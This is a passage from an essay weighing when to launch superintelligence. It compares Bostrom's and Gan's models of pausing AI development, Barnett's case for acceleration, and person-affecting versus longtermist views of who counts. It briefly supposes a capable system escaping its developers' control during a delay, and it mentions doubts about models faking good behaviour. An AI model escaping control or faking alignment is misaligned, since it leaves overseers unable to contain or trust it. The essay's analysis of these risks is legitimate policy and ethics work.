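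A year's delay that removes 67 points of risk easily passes the delay rule. People with much lower estimates of the risk can also conclude that a delay is worth it if they accept the assumption about productivity. Gan also tests a simpler 12-month pause at the start, which moves only the company's research chips to safety and cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If the risk at full speed were 10%, that pause would cut it by almost nine points, about four times the cut needed at Bostrom's death rate. If the risk were 1%, the pause would cut it by about 0.9 points, which is too little at Bostrom's death rate but enough at the real one.

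If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can be harmful. Limiting the computing power available for development raises the risk by 5.4 points in the scenario, because the world spends longer with each dangerous system. Making researchers use models at least nine months old also raises it, by 16.8 points in the version Gan tests. A full pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the early systems aren't very dangerous and the company has more computing power afterwards, so it gets through the dangerous stages faster. This result depends on the assumption that rushing through those stages isn't especially dangerous in itself.

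Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. If safety research stays equally productive throughout, Gan finds that the best time to pause is at the start of the 18 months, and that by the final month a pause raises the risk. The start remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting clearly helps only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn early becomes useless for later systems. The best pause then begins after about nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

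Much of the disagreement is about whether a capable system is dangerous while its developers delay its launch. In Bostrom's main models it poses no threat until launch, so researchers can take their time studying it, but in Gan's it could escape control in any month it exists. If developers can't contain such a system, they have to pause before they build it.

### Who gains from waiting?

Whether a delay is worth it to someone alive today depends heavily on their age and health. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch, so they lose nothing by waiting a year, and any reduction in the risk is a gain. Worldwide, someone just over 70 has nearly a 3% chance of dying each year. If the risk of AI catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay is worth it to them only if it lowers that risk by at least about 2.1 percentage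 points.

A patient with a 50% chance of dying within the year should not wait even if waiting made AI perfectly safe. An immediate launch would give them an 80% chance of survival, while a safe launch next year would give them only 50%.

Many people think that benefits to the worst off should count for more, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours launching sooner, because the poor have less to lose and the old and the sick have too little time left to wait for better odds. Although the populations of poor countries are younger, people there die earlier and on average have fewer years left than people in rich countries.

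The answer depends on what makes someone badly off. If it is having lived only a few years so far, children have the strongest claim, and they benefit from waiting. Bostrom rejects this measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment, when there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans, which in rich countries gives most priority to people around 80, because today's children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress.

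However, that ranking describes how people would fare without superintelligence. If the launch goes wrong, the worst-off people in history will include children who died at five. Someone who gives priority to whoever actually ends up worst off, rather than to whoever has the worst prospects beforehand, has a strong reason to wait.

Grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, but their children and grandchildren may want to hurry for the sake of the grandparents. Bostrom expects these effects of family ties to roughly cancel out.

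### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett, who favours accelerating AI, argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that delaying AI by a year would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He does not think a decade's delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of one point, because nearly a billion people who might have lived much longer would die in the meantime.

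A count of lives supports both verdicts. A one-year delay that removes ten percentage points of risk would save 830 million lives on average, while about 62 million people would die during that year. A ten-year delay that removes one point would save 83 million on average, while about 730 million of the people alive today would die during that decade, somewhat fewer than Barnett's "nearly a billion". But the first delay removes risk 100 times as fast as the second, and the real dispute is about cases in between. A one-year delay that removes one point would save slightly more lives than it lost, even if AI could have prevented every death that year.

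Barnett doubts that a delay would achieve even that. He thinks that extinction from AI is very unlikely and that technologies become safer mainly through use. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia improved because people used them widely, found out what went wrong and fixed it. He adds that current AI models have become better at following users' wishes and safety guidelines, and he sees no evidence that this good behaviour is faked.

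This is a good argument for deploying systems whose failures people can survive. Investigators can learn from a plane crash because it leaves most of the world unharmed. The argument is much weaker for the first system able to kill everyone, unless its faults also show up in weaker systems. Bostrom's two-phase model suggests a compromise, in which developers learn from each system under restrictions before releasing it widely.

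Barnett also argues that AI's dangers and benefits arrive together, since an AI able to build the molecular machines in some extinction scenarios could probably cure ageing too. When a commenter suggested speeding up medical AI while slowing down general systems, he replied that better medical AI wouldn't be enough because new treatments depend on the whole economy. For example, extra medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners without industries such as large-scale helium production. But the link between danger and benefit is weaker for other threats. Helping someone make a pathogen is probably much easier than curing ageing, so AI could become deadly well before it can extend anyone's life.

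### Häggström's criticism

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects less to Bostrom's arithmetic than to how people may use it. He notes that in some of the paper's cases, the advice is to launch AI immediately despite a 95% risk of killing everyone. In the basic timing model, that is the advice only if waiting makes AI no safer, so the choice is between launching now and never launching.

He thinks the model replaces people's preferences with a formula for their wellbeing. He guesses that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030, let alone 95%, for a chance to live to 1,000. He may be right, though some of them might refuse because they don't believe the offer. The objection still matters, because a planner who overrules the preferences of the people whose lives are at stake is no longer acting on their behalf.

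Häggström's own test is informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. This would be a real check on a few companies risking everyone's lives, but it would also let healthy people outvote the dying, who have the most to lose from waiting.

He also accuses Bostrom of writing what reads like a case for speed while leaving himself room to say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom has told critics online that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", referring to the paper's focus on existing people. He regards that focus as one part of a more complicated view, worth studying separately. That is a reasonable approach in philosophy, but a policymaker who reads only the abstract could easily miss that the paper covers only one part of the view.

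### How a pause could go wrong

Real pauses would be messier than the clean choice of timing that both men describe. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Badly written rules could produce paperwork instead of safety. Development might move to less careful countries, into secret projects, or into the military if the rules exempt national security. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a dangerous amount of state power.

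Chips and algorithms could also keep improving while the most advanced projects are paused. AI would then advance suddenly when the pause ended, and society would have no chance to adapt to the stages in between. Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these failures. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more funding for safety research from governments that reject a pause.

The chance that a temporary pause becomes permanent can outweigh the rest of the calculation. This might happen because whoever is in charge always finds a reason to wait a little longer. At a 20% risk of extinction, launching superintelligence gives people 1,120 more years on average, and never launching it gives them 40. A 10% chance that a pause becomes permanent is therefore as bad as adding nearly eight percentage points to the risk of extinction, and about four times as bad as a year's delay in Bostrom's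 model. With a pure time preference of 3%, it is as bad as adding about 2.4 points. These figures apply only if superintelligence would let people live that long.

The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. The risk is greatest with a strictly enforced international ban, because it would stop AI development everywhere. Bostrom sees less risk in a limited deal, such as one in which the United States and China stop large training runs for a fixed period and inspect each other's data centres. A moratorium by one government could also last too long, especially if it came from a broad political movement against AI.

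Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which a leading company uses its own lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Using three months of lead this way would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about half a percentage point at the death rate he assumes, or by a little over a tenth of a point at the actual death rate.

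## What is left out when only people alive today count?

The present-people reply doesn't depend on a person-affecting view, because an impersonal view also counts the eight billion people alive today. Anyone who holds an impersonal view can accept the whole reply and has a further reason to prevent extinction, since extinction would also rule out every good life that might come later.

This further reason makes little difference to whether a cheap and effective safety programme is worth funding. It matters more when safety is expensive, and most when safety means delaying AI.

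### How much more safety would an impersonal view buy?

*How Important Is Population Ethics* (2014), a blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, compares saving 100 million people from malaria with removing a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. About 7 billion people were alive at the time, so removing that risk would save 700 million of them on average. People should therefore choose to remove it whether they count only the living or also care about future generations.

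The two views lead to different choices when the effect on the risk is tiny. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines a donor with $4,500 who could either save one child from malaria or raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If humanity survives, the future will contain 10¹⁷ good lives. On average, the second gift therefore adds ten future lives but saves less than a millionth of a life among people alive today.

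Counting only people alive today, a $1 million safety grant does as much good as the same money spent on malaria nets if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 1 in 44 million, as calculated earlier. If 10¹⁷ future lives also count, a cut of 1 in 550 trillion is enough. Nobody can tell whether a grant has an effect that small, or even whether the effect is good or bad, so the impersonal view's lower threshold doesn't make it any easier to choose between grants.

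Some views fall between these extremes. In Jones's model, selfish citizens nearly doubled their spending when they cared about just one future generation. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer denies that we must create people because they would be happy, but accepts other moral reasons to avoid extinction.

### Which people does a person-affecting view count?

Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, sums up the basic idea in the slogan that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. This is appealing because if a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, nobody is worse off. As *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* puts it, this looks like a "victimless crime", and so perhaps no crime at all. But that child's life could have contained all the love,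 knowledge and achievement that make our own lives worth living.

Philosophers who accept the slogan disagree about who "someone" can be. A girl born in 2030 might die in an AI catastrophe in 2035. If only people alive now count, her death is no reason to spend anything on safety in 2026, but it becomes one on the day she is born. A government that held this view would refuse in 2026 to pay for protection that it knew it would want in 2030.

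Other philosophers count everyone who will exist whatever we choose. On this view, the girl counts if her parents would have her with or without the safety policy. A few research grants would probably not affect that, but a worldwide pause on AI would change people's jobs, incomes and daily routines. A couple who conceive at a slightly different time have a different child. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, argues that any policy with such wide effects eventually leads to an almost entirely different population. If the change is big enough, hardly any of the children conceived in the 2030s would exist either way, so this view ends up close to counting only people alive now.

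We could also count everyone who will in fact exist, which includes the girl if nobody prevents the catastrophe. But if a pause would have led her parents to have a different child, it wouldn't have saved her, because she would never have lived. If her five years were good, she is no worse off than if the pause had gone ahead.

| Who counts | Is her death a reason for the policy if she would be born either way? | Is it a reason if the policy would change which children are born? |
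|---|---|---|
| People alive now | No | No |
| People who will exist whatever we choose | Yes | No |
| People who will in fact exist | Yes | She counts, but the policy would not have saved her |
| Everyone who might exist (impersonal view) | Yes | Yes, because another child would have had a longer life |

The last column is hard for anyone but an impersonalist to accept. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit describes Clare, who could conceive a child now who would live to 40, or wait two months and have a different child who would live to 80. Most people think she should wait, even though the first child would have a life worth living and no complaint about it. By the same judgement, a pause is better if it replaces a child who dies at five with one who lives to 80.

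For a near-term catastrophe, these disputes affect only a small part of the death toll. About 85% of the victims of a catastrophe in ten years would be people alive today, and all the versions count them. The bigger disagreement is over the people who would be born afterwards if humanity survived.

No theory settles whether only people alive today should count. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, reports that every existing theory of how to compare populations faces serious objections, and that there are proofs that no theory can satisfy all the conditions people find compelling. Wilkinson gives an example of a problem with putting the present first. Suppose we can either have very good lives ourselves and leave a larger future population with lives that are merely okay, or have okay lives ourselves and leave them very good ones. If our choice also changes who is born, the first option is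 worse for nobody. But the second has more total wellbeing, a higher average and less inequality. Someone who prefers the first has to accept that all three advantages together can fail to make an outcome better.

It is therefore an advantage of the present-people reply that people can accept it without choosing a theory.

### Does longtermism ask too much of present citizens?

Shulman and Thornley think governments should not choose a policy based on the belief that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. In their example, a government with that belief could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even a very small risk, and build underground colonies whose residents were permanently cut off from the rest of the world. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts to pay for this, and voters would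 soon remove it.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would. The best measures against AI and pandemic risks already pass a cost-benefit test because they save so many people alive today. The extra measures a longtermist government would adopt would be less effective per dollar, and would often address risks that the first measures had already reduced.

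Longtermists and people who count only those alive today differ mainly in how they prioritize nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that one permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. A longtermist would therefore move some money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics.

"Almost as much" is Shulman and Thornley's judgement, with no number attached, and Jones's model casts some doubt on it. When all ten years of cost are counted, selfish citizens in the model would pay to remove about two-thirds of the removable part of a 10% risk, but none of a 1% risk. A longtermist government that spent half of GDP for ten years would remove nearly all of the removable part in both cases. Shulman and Thornley can reply that Jones's curve leaves out the cheap and very effective first projects on which their argument relies. A cost-benefit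 policy achieves most of the gain if those projects exist, but otherwise leaves a lot of risk in place.

Ord has objected that longtermists need not make extreme demands. Many people believe that all lives matter equally wherever they are lived, but few conclude that a government may take everything its citizens own and send it abroad. A longtermist can likewise accept limits on what people must sacrifice, and stricter limits on what a government may force them to sacrifice. Wilkinson defines longtermism as a claim about which options are best, not about what we are obliged to do, so his definition allows such limits.

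Ord also points out that people can have other reasons to find extinction especially bad. Some feel that they belong to a chain of about 10,000 generations and do not want theirs to break it. His own advice is modest. He says the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its income on existential risks. He would raise that at least 100-fold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, and perhaps aim for 1% in the longer term.

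The reply to Ord was that the criticism concerned only the best-known longtermist argument, which adds up the value of a vast number of future lives. Other longtermist arguments may well avoid extreme demands, but unlike cost-benefit analysis, they don't give officials a way to calculate how much a programme must reduce risk per billion dollars to deserve funding.

Ord seems right that longtermism doesn't commit anyone to extreme policies, and Shulman and Thornley are right that governments need a cut-off. But a precise cut-off is less useful than it sounds when officials have to guess how much a programme reduces the risk. The two sides also don't differ much on spending. The $400 billion package would cost about 0.2% of US GDP a year for ten years, and Ord's long-term target is about five times as high relative to income.

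Shulman and Thornley go further and say that longtermists should commit, in private as well as in public, to asking governments for no more than cost-benefit analysis supports. They think people will otherwise suspect longtermists of planning to burden people today for the sake of future generations, and shut them out. This is a demanding commitment for someone who believes that the remaining risk threatens 10¹⁷ lives.

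### Why delay divides the two views

A compromise on delay is much harder to find. Suppose AI could prevent every death, so 62 million people would die during a year's delay. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by just 1 in 1.6 billion. If only people alive today count, the cut has to be about 1 in 200, at the actual death rate and a 20% risk of extinction.

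Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be best on an impersonal view if they lower existential risk. Not every delay is worthwhile, since a pause could backfire or become permanent. Still, two people who agree on a safety budget could disagree by decades about when to launch superintelligence.

### What would only concern for the future pay for?

Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for things that would greatly improve humanity's prospects but do little for people alive today. Their main example is a refuge, a large, well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation.

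A refuge is a poor way to save people alive today. If one holds 1,000 people and has a 1% chance of saving them all, it saves ten lives on average, worth $142 million at the current US value of a statistical life. But the same refuge might let humanity survive a catastrophe that would otherwise end it. It would probably help more after a pandemic or a nuclear war than against a hostile superintelligence, which could look for survivors.

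Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend as much on refuges as present citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year. There are precedents for counting such concern. For example, the US Department of Justice once counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

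The usual objection to counting people's concern for benefits to others is that people also care about what others have to pay. That objection doesn't apply here, because future generations would benefit from the refuges without paying for them.

People's concern for the future seems to depend heavily on how researchers ask about it. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped humanity out. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Longtermists could take this as a sign that their arguments persuade people, but it also means that researchers could get almost any budget for refuges from a survey by changing how they word the questions.

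### "You and everyone you know"

If most safety work is worth funding for the sake of people alive today, its supporters may not need to mention the distant future. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Scott Alexander (2022) made this case to effective altruists, who often introduced AI risk by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. Alexander cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He wrote that for anyone under about 50, the danger was that AI might kill "you and everyone you know".

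This approach focuses the argument on whether the danger is real, which is the question that matters most, rather than on disputed philosophy. Alexander also thought the philosophy rarely changed what people should do. To make the two views disagree, he had to imagine a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and preventing a 1% chance of a war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for people alive today, but a longtermist would strongly prefer preventing the war. He doubted that anyone would ever face such a choice.

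The philosopher William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* defends longtermism, commented on Alexander's post that promoting a means instead of the goal behind it is risky. People who give up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which doesn't help if the goal was to spare animals. Similarly, people who care about AI only because it could kill them may learn that it could also give them very long and happy lives. If they think the danger is small by comparison, they may want AI sooner.

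That was a good prediction. Barnett's case for acceleration starts from the interests of people alive today, and Bostrom's calculations show how easily those interests can favour an early launch. MacAskill also worried that such people would lose interest if AI progress slowed, and would overlook futures in which humanity survives but AI locks in bad values. He thought a large part of the future's expected value could be lost that way.

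MacAskill cited tests in which messages about existential risk and messages about the long term did about equally well with the public. In the same research, AI came last among about ten risks that people wanted the government to prepare for. Polls from 2026 suggest that people now take the danger from AI much more seriously, so this evidence is out of date.

Alexander's message is accurate, and it is a fair way to ask for safety funding, which both views support. It is more misleading as an argument for a long pause if the speaker's real reason is the lives of people not yet born, because a listener who accepts only the stated reason might rightly oppose that pause.

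### Should public decisions rest on the interests of existing people?

In an online discussion with Bostrom about his paper on timing, Jan Kulveit objected less to counting only existing people than to how little the paper included of what they care about. People want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. A calculation based on years of healthy life leaves most of that out.

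Another critic compared the paper's perspective to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to avoid dying. By the same reasoning, the critic said, earlier generations should have risked humanity's survival for any faint hope of immortality. The critic argued that governments don't think this way, since they plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead. Almost any politician, on this view, would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if everyone alive could expect a happy life.

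Bostrom replied that most public decisions are based on an even narrower view than his paper's. He said voters and governments care fairly little about living foreigners, let alone people who might exist in future millennia. They spend far more on present citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, and leave large debts to their descendants. He added that the impersonal view in his earlier papers is even further from how governments behave. One commenter who agreed with him cited falling birth rates as a sign that people care more about their own families than about distant descendants.

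This shows that people give future generations less weight than themselves, but not that they give future generations no weight. The critic made that distinction, and the infertility example supports it. Someone who would accept a smaller pension to keep humanity going cares at least somewhat whether humanity goes extinct, even if they think little about the distant future.

A person-affecting view can take this into account. If existing people's hopes for humanity matter to them, extinction is bad for them in a way that a count of life-years leaves out. Bostrom acknowledges that people have such preferences, and says they belong in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he left for later. But they can change the result a great deal even in his own model.

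One reader of Bostrom's paper tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, selfish people in Bostrom's model would wait eight months and launch at a risk of 19%. People willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy could wait almost 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. At the actual death rate, they could wait even longer. The 10% figure is arbitrary, but researchers could ask people how much they would give up, which would be a better guide than birth rates or plans for nuclear waste.
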